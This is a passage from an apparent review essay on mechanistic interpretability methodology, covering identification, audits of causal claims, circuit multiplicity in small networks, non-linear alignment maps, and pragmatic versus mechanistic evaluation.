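Joshi and colleagues describe this using equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. The evidence identifies an answer only if every hypothesis in the class gives the same one. Suppose one autoencoder has a latent for speech with value 3 and a latent for music with value 1, while another stores their sum, 4, and their difference, 2. Both contain the same information and can reconstruct the activation equally well, so a low reconstruction error cannot show that the model has separate features for speech and music. Preferring solutions with few active latents narrows the choice but does not in general guarantee a unique answer.

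They apply the same reasoning to refusal. If an edit at some layer makes a model refuse more often, that does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against new prompts designed to get around refusals.

A defender of the checks can reply that neural networks are unusually easy to study. An interpretability researcher with the weights can set any activation to any value and rerun the same prompt, whereas an economist can't rerun a country's history with a different interest rate and has to worry about unrecorded causes. The researcher can therefore directly measure the effect of adding v, without the assumptions an economist would need.

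This reply is right about activations, but the identification argument is mostly about concepts. Even full access to the weights doesn't settle whether v stands for sentiment, because sentiment is not one of the numbers in the model. The argument is therefore much stronger against "v is the model's sentiment variable" than against "adding v makes reviews more favourable". Joshi and colleagues seem to accept something similar, since they propose that different uses need different degrees of identification. Steering may need only the right group of dimensions for a concept, while editing one piece of knowledge needs the individual elements.

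### Audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues also took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the kind of evidence behind each claim with the kind its wording implies. About half the claims could be read as going beyond their evidence, but this result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without meaning anything causal. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

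Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, summarise their position as "validation is not identification". They use "validation" to mean scores such as a circuit's faithfulness or the size of a patching effect. They looked for papers that use such a score to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two.

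| | Main audit | Extended audit |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10 | 30 |
| Coders | 1 | 2 |
| Material | Abstracts and main texts | Titles, abstracts and publication details |
| Papers with a section on identification assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Papers that use a validation score in place of such assumptions | 5, and 3 more in part | 19 to 26 |

The range in the last row depends on how Lin and Liu settle the many disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed on whether a paper discloses its assumptions for 57% of papers, when chance alone would have produced about 42%. Cohen's κ, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only (0.57 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42) = 0.26. When another coder went through the 30 papers again, the κ between the new and earlier verdicts on disclosure was only 0.08. Lin and Liu acknowledge that their counts are sensitive to the coding rules and that they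 chose the ten papers deliberately, so the results do not estimate how common the problem is.

The zero out of 30, which the paper treats as its most robust finding, provides almost no evidence because the coders read only abstracts, which could hardly contain a section on assumptions. The evidence for this finding is the zero out of ten, though six of those ten papers did discuss some assumptions elsewhere in the text.

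Validation and identification are also less distinct than the slogan suggests. Lin and Liu list several assumptions for patching, including that the proposed circuit contains every pathway that matters. They say that Wang and colleagues left this assumption unstated in their study of GPT-2 Small. But Wang and colleagues did test it when they validated their circuit for completeness, and they reported that the circuit failed the hardest tests.

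These problems do not undermine Lin and Liu's practical proposal. They want anyone who makes a causal claim to say so in the abstract, name the strategy that justifies the claim, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For the film-review vector, one entry might be: "We assume that the favourable and unfavourable reviews differ only in sentiment. If v steers much less well when recomputed from reviews matched for length, this assumption is false." Lin and Liu concede that such lists could become boilerplate. A listed assumption may still be false, but other researchers can see from it which experiment to run.

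### Many explanations of one small network

The identification argument says that several mechanisms *could* fit the same evidence. Two studies from 2025 tried to establish that they actually do. Both support the following argument:

1. A test justifies the claim that a network computes something in a particular way only if incompatible accounts fail the test.
2. Incompatible accounts of the same network often pass the standard tests together.
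3. So passing the standard tests does not justify the claim.

A hypothetical network that computes XOR illustrates how this happens. XOR equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden units, P and Q. Its output is 3P − 4Q, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs equal to 1 | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

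We could say that P detects whether *at least one* input is 1 and Q detects whether *both* are, so the output is "P and not Q". With different thresholds, we could instead say that P detects whether both inputs are 1 (when it exceeds 1.5) and Q detects whether at least one is (when it exceeds 0.25), so the output is "Q and not P". Both accounts fit every row of the table.

Patching can distinguish the two accounts. Suppose we patch the run with one input equal to 1, replacing P with its value from the run with no inputs equal to 1. The output becomes 3 × 0 − 4 × 0.5 = −2, which counts as 0. If P means "at least one", the patch changes it from true to false, so the output should become 0, as it does. If P means "both", it is false before and after the patch, so the output should stay at 1. The result is evidence against the account in which P means "both".

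In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ran such tests exhaustively on networks small enough for them to list every possible circuit. In one network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, they found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. Each circuit had an average of about 536 layer-to-layer consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543.

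These interpretations did not have to pass patching tests, so Méloux and colleagues tested two of the 56 logical formulas for XOR that their search produced. They looked for places in the network where each formula's intermediate steps could be, and found 159 ways of matching a formula to the network that predicted the result of every patch. Both formulas had such matches. Patching ruled out a wrong account in our small example, but in this network it could not even settle which of two formulas was right.

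The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of gate interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches that passed the patching tests rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one gate interpretation. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

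These counts probably overstate the disagreement between explanations, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one unimportant connection. They also come from tiny networks trained on simple tasks. Networks that had to compute up to four functions at once allowed fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models have to do far more than that. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to large models, but say that anyone who believes it doesn't needs to show why.

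Stricter criteria would help somewhat. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in the experiments, and it would be odd to reject an explanation because it needs one more unit than its rival. A better option is to require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, because a circuit that computes XOR after everything else has been deleted may not be the one the intact network uses.

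### Maps that fit any algorithm

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search learns a linear map, which amounts to rotating the activations until each variable lines up with its own coordinates. Nothing in the underlying theory, called causal abstraction, requires the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any reversible function φ. A patch then takes the form

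h := φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the variable's coordinates replaced by those of φ(s))

where h is the activation and s is the source activation. They proved that some φ makes every such patch behave exactly as the algorithm predicts, for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
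- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions about activations explain why the result holds. If every input produces a distinct activation, φ can act as a lookup table that maps each input's activation to the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can use the same kind of lookup to find the answer that the algorithm would now give and return an activation that leads to it. The map therefore computes the answer, and the later layers only have to output it.

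Such maps can also be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on Pythia models for the task of completing a sentence about two people with the right name. Their hypothesis was that the model has a variable for the order in which the names occur. The maps predicted the result of patching with 100% accuracy even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, so the problem also occurs in models that the theorem doesn't cover.

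An apparent localisation also disappeared with more flexible maps. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps worked well in the early layers and much less well in the third, which suggested that the variables were easiest to find early in the network. Non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer.

Researchers can't rely on the theorem's assumptions failing. Sutter and colleagues show that the assumption about distinct activations almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. It is more promising to restrict the map or test it harder:

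- **Linear maps.** In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps became accurate only as the model learned the task. But some concepts seem to be represented non-linearly, and a linear map would miss them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.
- **New inputs.** When the test sentences used names that were absent from training, the non-linear map failed. A lookup table would fail in the same way.
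- **Random networks.** If a map scores 100% on random weights, the same score on a trained network is no evidence about what the network learned.

Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more believable, but say they cannot justify this preference formally. The dilemma in their title is that a researcher who allows only linear maps has to assume the model represents the variable linearly, while one who allows any map can "find" almost any algorithm. Testing on new inputs looks like the best way to limit this problem, because the researcher does not need to know in advance how the model represents the variable.

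The two studies count against claims that a model implements a particular algorithm, or does so in a particular place, when the only support is a high score on a patching test. Neither study undermines the claim that adding v makes film reviews more favourable, because that claim involves no trained map and would be true however the model handles sentiment.

### Success on a task as the test

If several explanations of a model support equally good interventions, it may not matter which of them is right. This is the starting point of the practical view:

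1. Interpretability research is valuable because it helps people achieve things, such as finding and fixing a model's faults.
2. Success on a task that resembles the real goal is direct evidence of this kind of value.
3. Scores for how well an explanation fits a model's internals are at best indirect evidence of it.
4. So researchers should judge their methods by success on such tasks, and need not show that an explanation is unique.

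According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and co-authors argued in 2025 for choosing proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal. Barez and colleagues list this pragmatic approach as one of six orientations in the field, alongside an "ambitious" one that aims at complete mechanistic understanding. An engineer would also require a method to beat the alternatives. A steering vector that works less well than a sentence in the prompt is of little practical use, whatever it reveals about the model.

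The failures of indirect scores give the practical view considerable support. Automated interpretability scores were nearly the same for trained and random networks, and causal tracing did not predict which layer was best for editing a fact. Researchers who tested on the final task instead would have avoided both mistakes.

Joshi and colleagues reply that the practical view still depends on what it tries to avoid, which is ruling out other explanations for a method's success. Success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if whatever caused it will still be present under the new conditions. Luo and colleagues' anti-sycophancy vector, for example, succeeded with users who were wrong, but that success could not show whether the vector made the model more honest or just more likely to contradict people. To trust such a vector outside the test, a researcher has to rule out the second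 explanation, as the identification argument demands.

This is a good objection to careless use of proxies, but it does not show that researchers need a theory of the mechanism. The simplest way to separate the two explanations is to try the vector on users who are right, as Luo and colleagues did, and even a researcher who cares only about results has good reason to run that test. Identifying the mechanism also does not guarantee that a finding will transfer. A researcher could correctly identify how a model judges films and still be wrong about restaurants, because the model may judge them differently.

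The disagreement therefore matters most for conditions that nobody can test in advance, such as attacks that no one has invented yet, because further proxy tasks can't cover them. An explanation of the mechanism could in principle let researchers predict when an intervention will stop working, and Joshi and colleagues regard this as the main benefit of identification. But their evidence is mainly examples of interventions that failed on new inputs. There is no good record of cases in which researchers used identification to predict such failures correctly.

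### Whether localisation has to come first

Some researchers arrange the goals of interpretability in a fixed order, like the steps of debugging software:

1. To fix a fault in a targeted way, a researcher has to know which mechanism is responsible.
2. To guarantee that the fix works and breaks nothing else, the researcher needs a targeted fix.
3. So localisation, intervention and certification are successively stronger demands, and each depends on the one before.

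Certification here means a guarantee for *every* input in a stated domain, which is much stronger than a low failure rate in a sample.

Researchers can gain control over a model without first locating a mechanism. Wang and Veitch edited random attention heads, Hase and colleagues edited layers where tracing had found little effect, and Li and Li applied a simple shift to a model's output scores. All three interventions changed behaviour without relying on a located mechanism. Researchers also usually have to intervene to localise anything, because ablation and patching are themselves interventions.

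Defenders of the order can answer that these cases show control but not repair. An edit at a random head may override a fault while leaving its cause in place, as when an unlearning method suppresses a fact that retraining then brings back. They can also set a higher standard for localisation, under which the researcher searches for inputs where the behaviour occurs while the mechanism is inactive, or the reverse. If "fixing" means changing the mechanism that causes the fault, then it requires localisation by definition, but a user who wants the fault to stop may not care whether the mechanism has changed.

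Certification does not always need localisation either. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, so a researcher can run an altered model on all of them and certify its answers without looking inside it. Exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible as the domain grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. A guarantee for all of them would need a proof based on the model's structure, for example that no input can produce a certain output unless a certain component is active. Such a proof would require detailed knowledge of the relevant components, so the case for localising first is strongest for guarantees over large domains. The explanation would not have to be unique, since any account that is provably correct on the whole domain would do.

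### What a representation means

A researcher may control a behaviour through a component and still misunderstand what the component represents. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation. English does not mark the gender of "the doctor", but Spanish requires a choice between "el doctor" and "la doctora". Suppose that one neuron determines whether a model writes the masculine "el", and that in the researcher's data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. The neuron could then represent either "doctor" or "male".

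| Person in the sentence | In the data? | Active if it means "doctor" | Active if it means "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Female nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Female doctor | No | Yes | No |
| Male nurse | No | No | Yes |

If the neuron means "doctor", the model chooses the gender by profession, which is a bias. If it means "male", the model is only expressing a gender it has already been told. Intervening on the neuron doesn't help, because switching it on produces "el" in both cases. The argument can be put like this:

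1. An intervention on a component shows what the component does to the output.
2. What the component represents also depends on which inputs activate it.
3. Two concepts can coincide on every input that the researcher has tested.
4. So a causal effect does not settle what the component represents.

Testing the neuron on female doctors and male nurses separates the two concepts in the table, but the neuron may represent something else that nobody thought of, such as high social status. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that no method can separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data, so researchers need data in which one changes without the other. Researchers can therefore rule out the alternatives they name but can't show that none are left.

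A more radical reply is to drop the label and report only the effect. Someone who wants the model to write "la doctora" more often can just say "switching off this neuron makes the model write 'el' less often". This is reasonable as long as nobody relies on the label, but a company that uses the neuron as an alarm for gender bias does rely on it. If the neuron really means "male", the alarm will go off whenever a sentence mentions a man.

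### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

Other critics want general scientific standards rather than a theory of causation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition, citing work on individual neurons and on saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter. They urged researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that experiments could prove wrong.

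Interventions have answered part of this criticism, since a steering experiment can clearly fail. Lee and colleagues agree that causal methods do better by this standard, but they argue that many of the resulting claims still fall short. Intervening on a feature often affects several behaviours, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has the same effect as intervening on a quite different feature. They want claims to meet three requirements:

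- **Falsifiable:** a targeted test could in principle prove the claim wrong.
- **Reproducible:** the method finds the same mechanism across runs and under small changes to the inputs.
- **Predictive:** the claim anticipates which inputs will cause problems before anyone observes them.

The four checks cover falsifiability fairly well. The claim about v states the inputs, the dose and the comparison, so a result no better than the matched null would refute it. "The model has a sentiment direction" is much harder to refute, because after any failure a researcher can say the direction must be at another layer.

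Findings about mechanisms are harder to reproduce than findings about effects. Two laboratories could both find that adding v improves reviews, yet propose different circuits to explain why. If Méloux and colleagues' results carry over to large models, this should happen often, even when neither laboratory has made a mistake. A method could also find the same circuit every time merely because it always selects the same one of many equally good candidates.

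The checks test a claim only on the inputs it mentions, so prediction goes beyond what they require. Supporters of the identification view and the practical view could agree most easily on this requirement, because a correct forecast counts as success under both. Some modest examples exist, such as Billa's use of the logit lens to predict which concepts steering could control.
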